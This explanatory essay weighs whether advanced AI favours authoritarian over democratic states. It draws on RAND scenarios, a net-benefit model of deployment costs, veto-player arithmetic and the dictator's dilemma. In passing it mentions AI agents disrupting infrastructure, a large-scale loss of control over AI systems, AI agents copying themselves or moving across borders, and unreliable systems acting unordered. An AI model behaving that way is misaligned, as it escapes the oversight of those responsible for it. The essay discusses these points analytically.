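# Would advanced AI favour authoritarian states? The argument that central control manages the costs of rapid deployment

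## What the argument says and where it comes from

Analysts disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will strengthen authoritarian states or democratic ones. The question matters because the two countries furthest ahead in AI, the United States and China, have opposed political systems. Those who think AI favours authoritarian states argue that a government with few checks on its power can push the technology through an economy quickly and then contain the unemployment, unrest and accidents that follow. A democratic government that tries the same has to win over voters, courts, unions and a free press.

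An authoritarian regime, or autocracy, is a government that citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections. Centralised control means one authority can order firms, courts, media and local officials to act, and few bodies can block it. Most of the debate is about China because no other autocracy has AI laboratories close to the most advanced in the field.

The argument appears in its plainest form in a July 2025 report from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in California. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight worlds that might follow from the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. In the sixth, "Authoritarian Advantage", AGI systems "turn out to fundamentally favor authoritarian regimes because of their centralized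 control" and because those regimes can soften the harm from introducing AGI quickly. China takes the lead in putting AGI to commercial and social use. It gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering countries there surveillance technology, infrastructure investment and shared computing power. At home, automated surveillance lets rulers control information and identify dissidents with almost no errors, while robots take over low-skilled work. The United States, meanwhile, has high unemployment, growing civil unrest, and disinformation campaigns that weaken trust in its institutions. It turns inward, brings manufacturing home behind protectionist barriers, grows more slowly as a result, and strains relations with allies whose economies depend on China.

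In the story, robots replace low-skilled Chinese workers, but Pavel and colleagues do not say what becomes of those workers or who pays for them, though the argument needs both answers. They describe unemployment only in America. Some of America's troubles in the story also have little to do with its being a democracy. Any government can choose protectionism, and a lead in commercial AI would probably bring China influence abroad under any form of government.

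### How RAND arrived at the scenario

Pavel and colleagues arranged their scenarios on two axes. The first is whether several actors are in a tight race to develop AGI or a single one leads. The second is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development. For each of the eight combinations, they wrote a short story and then discussed the assumptions behind it. "Authoritarian Advantage" is the combination in which China is the single leader.

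The word "centralised" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. On RAND's axis it describes AGI development with one leader, while in the argument about authoritarian states it describes a political system. A democracy could lead a centralised AGI effort, as the United States does in the fifth scenario, "The New '90s". There the American government takes direct control of AI development, and policymakers and companies find ways to manage the social disruption. Americans fail to cope with the disruption in the sixth scenario, but this difference comes from the assumptions built into each scenario.

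Their approach draws on assumption-based planning, a RAND technique in which planners identify the assumptions a plan depends on and watch for signs that one is failing. They chose the eight scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, warned that the set was incomplete, and wrote that none was a prediction.

Pavel and colleagues also interviewed 26 people, including AI researchers, writers on geopolitics and former policymakers. The interviewees discussed an earlier list of scenarios that did not include "Authoritarian Advantage", so that scenario is not a summary of what they expect. The earlier list had a "New Renaissance" in which AGI develops under strict controls, a halt to development, and three kinds of failed governance, in which AGI itself becomes dominant, one country or alliance seizes control of it, or non-state groups use it to create disorder. The scenario in which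 one country seizes control is the closest to "Authoritarian Advantage", but it does not specify that country's political system. Pavel and colleagues developed the final eight scenarios afterwards, from the interviews and further reading.

The interviewees spoke about disruption only in general terms. Nearly all of them worried that society would not withstand the changes that even a well-behaved AGI would bring, and the published summary of their views does not exempt autocracies. Most were experts in AI, which the authors list as a possible source of blind spots. This is a serious limitation for a claim about political systems.

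RAND gives some grounds for the scenario: Chinese experiments with AI in urban planning, the scale of existing Chinese surveillance, the possibility that AGI could serve a ruler as a truthful adviser, and the friction that privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation create in democracies. These concern coordination, repression, information and speed, but none bears directly on unemployment or accidents. RAND therefore assumes, rather than finds, that authoritarian governments can manage the damage.

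An earlier RAND paper, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (2023), did not make the assumption. Pavel, Ke and colleagues offered four scenarios, and the one that favoured China depended on state funding, data from a huge population, and the sharing of computing resources among industry, universities and government. They consulted experts who thought a major Chinese breakthrough highly unlikely, but added that China might still do better than the United States at integrating existing technology into its workflows, weapons and systems. The idea that China could win on deployment was therefore already present in 2023, before the idea that it would win by containing the consequences.

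### Five claims inside one argument

The shortest statement of the argument comes from Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute, who rejects it. In a column for The Korea Times, *China's biggest weakness on AI* (2026), he wrote that an authoritarian state can be a "deployment machine", overriding workers' resistance and putting down protests, whereas liberal democracies are "deliberation machines". In this form the argument is hard to test because it combines at least five separate claims, and a reasonable person could accept some and reject others.

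1. Fast deployment is costly. Deployment costs are the harms that follow from putting AI into wide use, such as job loss, unrest, disinformation, accidents and misuse. The argument needs them to be large and to arrive faster than ordinary institutions can absorb them. If they turn out small or slow, special powers to manage them are worth little.

2. The costs decide which countries gain. A country's net benefit from AI is what it gains from using the technology minus its deployment costs, added up over time. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats the competition between nations as a contest over that sum. But a country might also come out ahead because it has better models, more chips or more capital, while handling the damage no better than its rivals.

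3. Central control lowers the costs. This has to be true of the harms themselves and not just of the number of people who complain about them. Evidence that a government can clear a square of protesters does not show that it can find them work.

4. Democracies cannot match this. It is not enough that democratic governments find disruption hard. They would have to lack any equivalent means of dealing with it. Frey's counterexample in The Korea Times is Denmark, where employers can dismiss people fairly easily but the state pays generous unemployment benefits and helps with retraining and the search for new work.

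5. The gain outlasts the side effects of control. Fear and censorship may keep a country calm through the first years of a rapid rollout and still leave its rulers badly informed, or its people angrier, ten years on.

Two ideas from the study of dictatorship cast doubt on that last claim. The first, the dictator's dilemma, is that the more people fear a ruler, the less he can trust what they tell him about their loyalty or the state of the country. Subordinates report good news because delivering bad news is dangerous. Pavel and colleagues take the term from the economist Ronald Wintrobe's 1998 book on the political economy of dictatorship.

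Preference falsification means publicly stating a view one does not privately hold, out of fear or for gain. Suppose a clerk loses her job to an AI system but tells a local official that she supports modernising the economy. The official now believes that the policy is popular, and so does the clerk's neighbour, who lost his job the same week and said the same thing. Neither the government nor the neighbours can tell how much discontent there is, and it may surface all at once.

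The full conclusion, that authoritarian countries gain a permanent advantage, needs all five claims. Someone who gave each an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the full conclusion about one chance in three. The claims are surely not independent, so the figure only illustrates how quickly confidence should fall as an argument adds claims. A more modest conclusion, that a ruling party could stay in power through a wave of AI unemployment by suppression alone, needs much less. It could hold even if the party's people suffered the full harm and democracies handled their own unemployment better.

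### What a government can do with a cost, and who may gain

"Managing" the consequences of AI can mean three different things. A government can reduce the harm. Frey reports in The Korea Times that Chinese regulators suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide after a mass failure of driverless taxis in Wuhan in 2026. A government can compensate the people harmed. Under England's Old Poor Law, parishes had a legal duty from 1601 to relieve the able-bodied poor, and as the country industrialised most parishes paid cash to people who were out of work or earning little. Or a government can suppress complaint by stopping people from acting on the harm. In 1812 Britain sent the army against the Luddites, workers who smashed machines, and made machine-breaking a capital offence.

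The effects depend on which of the three a government uses. Suspending licences may prevent accidents, but it also slows the rollout, and speed was supposed to be the authoritarian advantage. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Beijing's commitment to stable employment already slows the rollout in a similar way. Compensation lets the rollout continue and moves the cost from displaced workers to taxpayers. It requires money and a working benefits system, and the power to give orders can't replace either. Frey puts China's public social spending at around 10 per cent of national income, less than half the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Centralised control gives the clearest advantage in suppression, which courts, newspapers and unions usually obstruct. But suppression does nothing to relieve the people harmed, and the government must also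 pay to enforce it.

Writers on the subject often say that AI "benefits" authoritarian states without saying whether they mean the regime, the country or the people. The regime may survive longer, the country may gain power over others, and the people may live better or worse. *Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) is about the regime. It argues that repression takes a great deal of labour and leaves a leader dependent on the loyalty of his security forces, and that AI eases both problems. RAND's account of Chinese technology winning influence in Africa and Latin America is about the country. For the people, Frey's examples are South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments held down independent unions during industrialisation while factory jobs multiplied and living standards rose. In both places, the regime, the country and the people gained more or less together. But a party can also hold on to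 office while the economy stagnates, and a country can grow stronger while many of its workers grow poorer.

### Who holds which position

The belief that a new way of organising an economy will favour dictatorships is older than AI. During the Cold War many Western intellectuals and policymakers feared that Soviet central planning might prove superior to markets. Pavel and colleagues cite *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, as an example of such speculation. By 1991 events had shown the fear to be unfounded. Pavel and colleagues reply that AGI could repair weaknesses of authoritarian government that nobody could repair then.

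A confident prediction in the other direction has also failed. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) recalls that twenty years ago few observers expected China to become a serious rival to American technological leadership, because they thought authoritarian countries could not foster innovation. Together, the two episodes are a reason to distrust general claims about which political system a technology suits, though neither settles anything about AI.

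Most people who now argue that AI favours authoritarian states mean that it helps their regimes survive. In a 2025 essay carried by both interest.co.nz and the Oman Observer, the political scientist Ian Bremmer returned to a curve he drew two decades earlier, which relates a country's openness to its stability. On that curve, tightly closed autocracies are stable, mature democracies are more stable still, and the countries in between are fragile. Bremmer expects AI to make both ends more fragile at first. Later, as the technology improves and control over the best models becomes more concentrated, he thinks the curve could flip, making closed systems more stable than open ones. His essay treats state control of the economy as an asset for the Chinese Communist Party, but he is measuring stability.

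Qi reaches a similar view in *AI Favors Autocracy, But Democracies Can Still Fight Back*, based on surveillance, censorship and disinformation. Cameras and monitoring software help rulers find opponents, and people who believe they are being watched begin to censor themselves. China also sells the equipment abroad, often with soft loans, so poorer autocracies can afford it. Qi argues that AI favours autocracies in the near term only if democracies are negligent in responding to its destructive uses, which means democratic governments can prevent the advantage. Qi also argues that autocratic leaders care more about keeping their positions than about the good of their people, and so take less interest in using AI for health care, the environment or disaster response. If that is right, such leaders are less likely to use their powers to reduce the harm from AI, and have more reason to suppress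 complaints about it.

*2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, makes both kinds of claim, about regimes and about countries. On regimes, it argues that authoritarian rule has always been limited by its need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. On countries, it describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China more than makes up the difference by adopting AI faster under AI Plus, the national programme its State Council set out in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and government.

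Anthropic has a commercial interest in this analysis. It competes with the Chinese laboratories, and it asks the American government to tighten their access to advanced chips and to stop them from training on the outputs of American models. That interest is a reason to examine the paper's argument closely, though not to dismiss it. The paper's two futures differ mainly in American policy on chips and copying, and autocracy itself does not give China the edge in either. Anthropic names "resilience", the ability to keep a country politically stable through the economic transition, as one of four fronts in the competition, alongside the quality of models, adoption at home and distribution abroad. It ranks the quality of models first and says that it will not focus on resilience. It leaves open which system copes better with the disruption.

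In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes is more sceptical that AGI would translate into national power. He argues that building AGI would not automatically bring the United States or China geopolitical dominance, because the state that had it would still need to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that would not work. He lists five ways AGI could shift the balance between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI systems, and downstream political effects. Harms from deployment, such as unemployment and unrest, fit most naturally under the political effects, so on this account they are one influence among several. Stokes also advises Washington to build programmes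 that cushion the effects of AGI on society, which makes sense only if a democracy can manage at least some of those harms.

In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) object that people often assume an authoritarian advantage without examining it. They judge that AI has neither given established autocracies total control nor weakened them. They see the larger danger in partly authoritarian countries, whose governments can now buy surveillance systems that China took decades to build. The journal article *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* accepts that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run, but argues that large-scale predictive control forces rulers to choose between more false positives, in which the system flags harmless people as threats, and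 more false negatives, in which it misses real threats.

Evidence that AI helps a regime hold power does not show that it makes the country stronger. If surveillance cameras halved the number of protests in a Chinese city, that would support Bremmer and Qi, but it would not show that the city's firms were using AI more productively than firms in Ohio, or that anyone had helped the workers those firms dismissed. If the cameras also made people afraid to report a dangerous machine, they could keep the party secure while the country suffered the resulting accidents.

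## Theory: when central control would lower the cost of fast deployment

The idea that countries compete over net benefit comes from Jackson, writing for RAND in July 2026. He starts from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which argues that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and too fast for anyone to step in. AI agents, which act without waiting for a person's approval, make both problems worse when a firm connects them to a power grid or a supply chain. Jackson therefore expects damaging AI incidents to become routine. He compares the race to develop advanced AI to a sprint, and what follows to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of using it while bearing the costs of accidents, misuse and displaced workers.

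He describes four possible futures, ranging from a large net benefit for the world to a large net cost, and is most interested in the middle two, where benefits and costs are nearly equal. He imagines a country that loses the sprint and adopts AI later, getting similar benefits but keeping its costs 5 per cent below the winner's. If AI is slightly beneficial overall, this country eventually overtakes the winner. If AI is slightly harmful, the winner's losses grow each year while the late adopter makes a small net gain.

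Jackson writes about resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, and does not argue that autocracies have more of it. He finds measures against AI risk in both Chinese and American national plans, but notes that neither government treats them as a source of national advantage. Much of what he recommends needs no central command. Firms would limit what their agents can do, infrastructure operators would keep manual back-ups, local emergency services would rehearse, and the public would report AI systems that misbehave. To predict an authoritarian advantage from his model, one must also claim that central control produces the 5 per cent saving.

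### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the leading country gains 100 a year from AI and bears costs of 95, so it nets 5. A rival adopts AI five years later and also gains 100 a year, but its costs are 5 per cent lower, at 90.25, so it nets 9.75. The leader has accumulated 25 by the time the rival starts. The rival then closes the gap by 4.75 a year and draws level about 10.3 years after the leader began.

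Now suppose that the controls that lower the rival's costs also slow its adoption of AI. If its gains fall to 95 while its costs stay at 90.25, it nets 4.75 a year, which is less than the leader's 5, and it never catches up. Smaller losses of speed also matter a great deal:

| Rival's yearly gain | Rival's yearly cost | Rival's yearly net benefit | Years from the leader's start until the rival draws level |
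|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.25 | 9.75 | 10.3 |
| 98 | 90.25 | 7.75 | 14.1 |
| 96 | 90.25 | 5.75 | 38.3 |
| 95 | 90.25 | 4.75 | never |

Central control helps only if it reduces the costs of rapid deployment by more than it reduces the gains. Showing that an authoritarian government can prevent some harm is not enough, because banning AI would prevent most of the harm but also give up the gains.

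The result also depends on costs being almost as large as gains. If the leader's costs were 20 instead of 95, a 5 per cent saving would be only 1 a year, and the rival would need 405 years to catch up. If AI is mostly beneficial, being slightly better at managing its harms matters very little, and the country that adopts it first and most widely wins.

Jackson makes two simplifications. He holds each country's costs constant over time, although they probably depend on speed. In RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario, China is the leader rather than the late starter, and if its costs were lower and constant, it would stay ahead. But if deploying faster raised its costs from 95 to 100, a 5 per cent saving would only cancel the increase. Jackson also sets aside who within a country bears the costs. A ruler may count the profits of state firms and ignore the lost wages of the clerks they dismissed.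 This does not raise the country's net benefit, though the ruler may believe it does.

Jackson points out that a late adopter may also suffer from the leader's accidents before it gets any benefits of its own. If that harm came to 2 a year during its five-year wait, the late adopter would draw level with the leader after 12.4 years instead of 10.3. Central control at home can't prevent accidents in another country, although a government can prepare for their effects.

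### What each lever does

A centralised state can direct credit, restrict products, censor alarming news, police protest and order firms to keep staff. The best theoretical case for central control concerns this last power and comes from *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). In its model, competing companies automate more than is good even for their own owners, because workers are also customers.

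In the paper's illustrative figures, a worker earns 100 and AI can do her job for 30, so her employer saves 70 by replacing her. She recovers 30 per cent of her income from a new job or benefits. She would have spent half of the other 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, her employer loses only 3.5 of those sales and its nine rivals lose the other 31.5. Each firm therefore weighs a saving of 70 against its own loss of 3.5 rather than the industry's loss of 35. Each further job is harder to automate, so the firms eventually stop, but by then they have automated 1.9 times as much as would maximise their combined profits. With a very large number of firms, the ratio is 2.

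Firms can't solve this by agreement, because each one gains by automating regardless of what the others do. An authority that can command all of them could solve it, but a ban on replacing workers would go too far. In the same model with very many firms, a ban leaves combined profits no higher than unrestrained competition does, because the ban forgoes all the savings from AI, while competition uses them up in lost sales and installation costs. Workers would prefer the ban, but the country would give up the gains it wanted from AI.

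Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates it, which is 31.5 in the example. Firms would then automate only the jobs where the savings are large, and the government could spend the revenue on retraining. A democracy can levy such a tax, since its tax authority can already demand payroll records. Layoffs also reduce an industry's sales less if it sells mostly abroad, because the workers it dismisses aren't its main customers. This argument for central control is therefore weaker in an economy that depends heavily on exports.

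An order to keep staff therefore reduces unemployment, but the employer gives up the savings from automation. The order also does little for people who have yet to find a first job, since a firm can obey it and still stop hiring.

Directing credit is mainly a way to compensate people harmed by automation. A government can tell state banks to lend to firms that hire displaced workers, or to towns where a large employer has closed, so that money reaches people without a new benefits system. Some borrowers later fail to repay, and savers or taxpayers cover the loss. In the meantime, better firms that those banks turned away grow more slowly. Directed credit can also speed up automation by financing firms that buy robots, so a government that uses it for both purposes may end up paying for the layoffs as well as the compensation.

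A power to give orders looks most useful for restricting products, which reduces harm directly. Jackson asks what happens when an AI agent disrupts local infrastructure from inside a data centre. American emergency managers have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building. Their authority to cut off a data centre is much less clear, and they could find themselves negotiating with several parties as the damage spreads. A government that could order the shutdown would avoid that delay. But Jackson adds that a data centre runs systems for many customers at once, and unless its operators have prepared, nobody may be able to tell quickly which one to stop. Legal power does not solve this problem, so an official who can order any shutdown may still have to switch off a hospital's records along with the faulty agent. A democratic legislature can also gain some of the same speed by granting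 emergency powers in advance.

Censoring alarm usually suppresses complaints without reducing the harm behind them. But if a false rumour about an AI failure starts a run on a sound bank, stopping the rumour prevents a real loss. A government that punishes people for spreading alarm also loses many true reports of AI misbehaviour. Jackson wants a public channel for such reports, modelled on the American "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism, because ordinary users will notice failures that officials do not. He also wants credible investigations after an incident, so that people trust the repairs.

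Governments can also suppress opposition by policing protest. AI makes this cheaper, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI extends the reach of surveillance and predictive policing while making it harder to hold anyone responsible. The paper also stresses that such practices occur outside authoritarian states, so any government willing to use them can gain some of the advantage.

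Suppression can still lower a country's costs, because unrest is expensive. Suppose that 15 of the leader's 95 in yearly costs comes from riots and strikes, and 80 comes from lost income, accidents and fraud. To save 4.75 by policing alone, a government would have to eliminate nearly a third of the cost of unrest, or more than half if the extra policing cost 3 a year. The other 80 would remain. Even if AI surveillance reduces protest, its effect on national net benefit is limited by the cost of the unrest it prevents.

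### Fewer vetoes, faster mistakes

Political scientists use the term veto player for a person or body whose consent a policy needs. An American law normally needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, and a court may strike it down afterwards. In a centralised autocracy, the leader and a few colleagues may be the only veto players. Such a government can act faster, which is probably the strongest part of the case for an authoritarian advantage.

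Having fewer veto players also lets more bad policies through. Suppose each veto player independently blocks 10 per cent of good policies and 40 per cent of bad ones. With one veto player, 90 per cent of good policies and 60 per cent of bad ones pass. With three, 73 per cent of good policies and 22 per cent of bad ones pass. Which system does better depends on how much harm a missed good policy does compared with an adopted bad one. One veto player is better if AI unemployment arrives within months and the remedies are easy to reverse, while three are better if a mistaken policy would put a faulty system into every hospital in the country.

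Mistakes under central control also tend to be larger, since the same order applies everywhere at once and nobody can force the government to narrow it or try it in one province first. A leader who faces few veto players can reverse a policy quickly, which a divided government often can't. But he has to learn that the policy is failing and be willing to admit it.

War offers some evidence on the value of slower decisions. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research finding that democracies have won a disproportionate share of the wars they fought. One explanation is that they choose their wars more carefully, because opponents of a war can speak and leaders who lose one may lose office. He warns that the causation is uncertain, since democracies may win for other reasons, such as better-educated soldiers. AI policy also differs from war because a government can't decline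 the whole contest and wait for an easier one.

How fast a government moves also depends on the problem it faces, not just on its number of veto players. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the sluggish response to climate change. Many of the same governments, with the same constitutions, were responsible for both. He suspects that AI may resemble climate change, because its harms could be gradual, spread out and politically contested. If so, democracies would respond late. That would be a weakness, but an autocracy would also need a reason to respond early to a slow harm that falls mostly on people without power.

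### Workers and soldiers

Von Knebel argues that rulers gave ordinary people the vote because they needed them. Rulers raised mass armies more easily when they offered soldiers political rights in return, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Rulers also needed taxes to pay for those wars, and industry needed educated workers. Meanwhile, economic growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor in some countries, so elites had less to fear from voters who wanted to redistribute wealth. Elites also had less to fear when they could move their wealth abroad, because this limited how heavily any government could tax it.

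Advanced AI could reverse several of these conditions. If robots staff the factories and drones fight the wars, elites lose less when citizens refuse to work or serve. If ownership of AI concentrates wealth, the wealthy have more to lose when voters choose redistribution. Better surveillance makes revolt easier to prevent. Von Knebel concludes that both the economic and the military changes could lead elites to see democracy as a burden with no benefit.

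*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay published at Georgetown University, extends the argument to the middle class, which has often had the money and the motive to campaign for legal rights. AI threatens its office jobs sooner than manual work. The essay compares the result to a rentier state, a country whose government gets its income from oil or minerals and needs neither a large workforce nor much tax from its citizens. Such governments can use that income to pay their security forces and buy public acquiescence.

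This is a serious argument that AI could help autocratic regimes survive. It is a much weaker argument that they will manage the costs of AI, and in one respect it suggests the opposite. Suppose a strike would cost a regime 50 in lost output. The regime then has reason to spend up to 50 on keeping workers content. Once machines do most of the work, the same strike might cost it only 5, and cheap policing might reduce even that. This makes the regime safer, but it also gives it much less reason to retrain workers, pay them benefits or slow down automation, even as automation harms them more.

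Von Knebel accepts that rulers might keep providing basic services to secure their position, as the Gulf monarchies do. He thinks such autocracies could be the most stable of all because they would have some popular support. But citizens would then depend on whatever the ruler thought was enough to keep them quiet. A generous ruler could still treat them well, but the theory gives no reason to expect generosity once rulers no longer face the threat that motivated it.

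The historical argument also explains how countries became democratic better than it predicts whether they will remain so. Existing democracies have elections, parties and courts that don't immediately disappear when the army buys drones. Barak argues that while those institutions last, a government could not ignore economic harm that AI caused to most voters. Norway is a counterexample to the comparison with oil states. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that it is rich in minerals, remains a democracy and invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. The same paper estimates that in twelve industrial economies a fall in labour's share of income would raise wages, so workers' pay need not fall when their share does. It adds that political dangers could follow if workers own little of the capital. Von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is young,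 which leaves few cases to generalise from.

Barak worries more that the institutions would not last. Human officials can leak documents, report abuses or resign when a government orders them to go after its opponents, but AI systems doing the same work would not. The Georgetown essay predicts that autonomous weapons would be similarly "loyal" when used against protesters. Such weapons would help a dictator who fears that his soldiers will refuse to fire.

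In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch disputes this view and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people with threats and appeals to loyalty, and neither works on an AI agent. It can't suffer in prison, and any devotion it expresses to the Party is simulated. It can also copy itself or move across borders. AI also makes workers redundant in countries whose governments justify their rule by delivering economic growth. Veitch probably overstates the importance of punishment. A government can retrain an AI system or switch it off, and it does not need to frighten a drone that reliably follows orders. His objection holds if the systems are unreliable, because machines that replace soldiers who might disobey could themselves do something nobody ordered.

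### The narrow corridor

In a related theory, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. They call a state that is too weak an absent Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign, and one that is too strong a despotic Leviathan. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, ask how AGI would affect this balance between state and society.

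They see a danger on each side. On the despotic side, AI makes monitoring cheap because software can watch every camera continuously, whereas officers used to review recordings only after someone reported a crime. This could lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every minor breach of rules written on the assumption that officials would use discretion. Their example is Tesla's self-driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. American regulators made the company recall the software in 2022, though police rarely stop human drivers for doing the same. A government that could monitor every citizen this closely could enforce any rule it chose.

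AI could also lead to an absent state, one too weak to govern, by strengthening people and groups outside it. They could use AI to hide money, invent identities and generate more activity than officials can follow. New organisations made up largely of AI agents might outcompete public institutions and make the government seem irrelevant. Autocracies would face these pressures too, and an autocracy that restricts AI to prevent them gives up some of the gains it wanted from rapid deployment.

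The theory therefore gives little support to the idea of an authoritarian advantage. It describes two opposite dangers without estimating which is larger, so almost any outcome would fit it. Bullock and colleagues think AGI could strengthen both kinds of state. They also expect dispersed power to help free societies adapt to shocks, because people can point out failures and voters can remove those responsible.

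A state may detect a great deal through surveillance and still manage badly. In one reported case, a tax department adopted a system to detect fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist. The department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

### The J-curve

In *Can democracy survive AI?*, Ian Bremmer (2025) uses his J-curve of openness and stability to make a more definite prediction about timing. He expects AI to weaken open and closed systems alike at first, and later to favour closed ones. He reasons from earlier changes in technology. The early internet spread information, which favoured open societies. Later, governments and large companies gathered enormous quantities of data and used them to influence what people see, which favoured closed societies. He expects AI to strengthen this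 second trend.

Timing is a problem for the argument that central control can manage the harms of rapid deployment. Mass layoffs, accidents and public anger are likely to be worst during a rapid rollout. On Bremmer's account, that rollout may well come when closed systems are more fragile than before. A regime would have to survive this period before it could benefit from the later one. It might slow the rollout in response, but it would then lose the advantage of speed.

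Bremmer also says that decentralised open-source models, which anyone can run and modify, could prevent the second stage. He points to engineers in Taiwan who are building one on top of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He notes that earlier technologies, from the printing press to broadcasting, disrupted politics until new institutions restored a balance. The curve is a sketch, not an estimate from data, so it can't be used to predict how long each stage would last or how large the change would be.

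He also does not predict that China would defeat a democratic United States. In his pessimistic future, American technology companies gain so much influence that the United States also becomes centralised, and both countries dominate at the expense of their citizens, while Europe and Japan fall behind. A centralised United States would share whatever advantage central control gives China.

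## Theory: whether AI solves the autocrat's information problem

A government can manage a harm only if it finds out about it. If a hospital's AI system keeps recommending the wrong dose, or a city's firms have dismissed 20,000 clerks, somebody has to report this accurately and somebody with power has to believe the report. Autocracies have often been bad at this. Some people who expect AI to favour autocracies think it will fix the problem. If it doesn't, the power to shut down a data centre or direct credit is much less useful, because rulers will often use it in the wrong place or too late.

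### Why rulers lack information

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek published "The Use of Knowledge in Society", an essay against central planning. He argued that an economy depends on local, short-lived knowledge, such as a shipping agent's knowledge of which vessel will sail half empty this week. No central office could collect all of it before it went out of date, and people often can't put what they know into words. Economists call this the knowledge problem. Prices overcome it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why.

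In Wintrobe's account, the dictator's dilemma comes from fear, whereas Hayek's shipping agent might be willing to tell the planners everything and still be unable to. Faster computers may help the agent, but they don't give a frightened official any reason to be honest.

Both problems are worse in some autocracies than in others. China has markets, so prices already supply much of the information that Soviet planners lacked. But prices don't show how angry dismissed clerks are, or whether a machine is unsafe when nobody dares to report accidents. Fear also varies between autocracies. In the World Values Survey, which puts similar questions to people in many countries, respondents in China skip questions about their government unusually often, while respondents in most other autocracies don't.

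Rulers also have partial remedies that are much older than AI. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) mentions petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read. These let a government learn what the public thinks without letting citizens learn each other's views.

### Planning by computer in the Soviet Union

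Long before machine learning, economists hoped that computers would solve the knowledge problem. In a 1967 essay, "The Computer and the Market", the Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote that an electronic computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second. He regarded the market as an older and slower calculating device.

The most ambitious Soviet attempt came from Viktor Glushkov, who ran a computing institute in Kyiv. In the early 1960s he began planning a national network, later known as OGAS, with a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. The finance ministry and the statistical administration fought over who would control it, and in 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full version. Ministries built their own systems instead, many of which could not exchange data. The historian Benjamin Peters,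 in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames the project's failure on this infighting more than on any shortage of technology.

The network's failure shows that officials who hold information may refuse to share it. It doesn't prove that planning by computer is impossible, since nobody built the network. The network would also have carried false reports, because Soviet planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output. A manager whose plan called for 100 tractors, but whose factory could make 120, was better off making 102 and hiding the spare capacity. Even a perfect computer would then have planned as if the factory could make only 102.

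### The case that AI changes this

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argues that AI may reverse dictatorships' old disadvantage in processing information. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people, while dictatorships concentrate them. In the twentieth century no central office could process everything it received, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet economy fell far behind. AI can process huge amounts of information in one place, and it learns better from more data. A government that ignored privacy and pooled the records of a billion people would therefore get better algorithms than one with partial records on a million.

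In the Axios article *Artificial intelligence is giving tyrants a brand new advantage*, Andrew Ng, who founded AI laboratories at Google and Baidu, expects data and fast computing to make central planning a more serious rival to the free market. The neuroscientist Nicholas Wright replies in the same article that a vast new system of control would be expensive, and that it is still uncertain whether autocracies could run one cheaply enough to compete.

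Harari's best example is medical research, where a government would gain a great advantage by ordering all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to share their health records. People can't change their DNA to please an official, so more of this data does improve a model. Payroll records and satellite images are also fairly hard to fake. If a mayor reports 5,000 layoffs and the payroll records show 20,000 fewer salaries, software can flag the difference, which an official might be afraid to do.

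People choose their words about their ruler knowing who may be listening, so what they say may not show what they think. Harari imagines North Korea getting round this with a bracelet that measures blood pressure and brain activity when the wearer looks at a picture of Kim Jong Un. But the bracelet might detect anger without detecting its cause, so a man still angry from a quarrel with his brother could be mistaken for a dissident.

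Pavel and colleagues at RAND focus more on advice. They suggest that AGI systems, "inherently loyal and presumably truthful", could end the dictator's dilemma by giving rulers information that subordinates withhold. They think this ability alone could significantly improve an autocrat's decisions and make his regime more stable.

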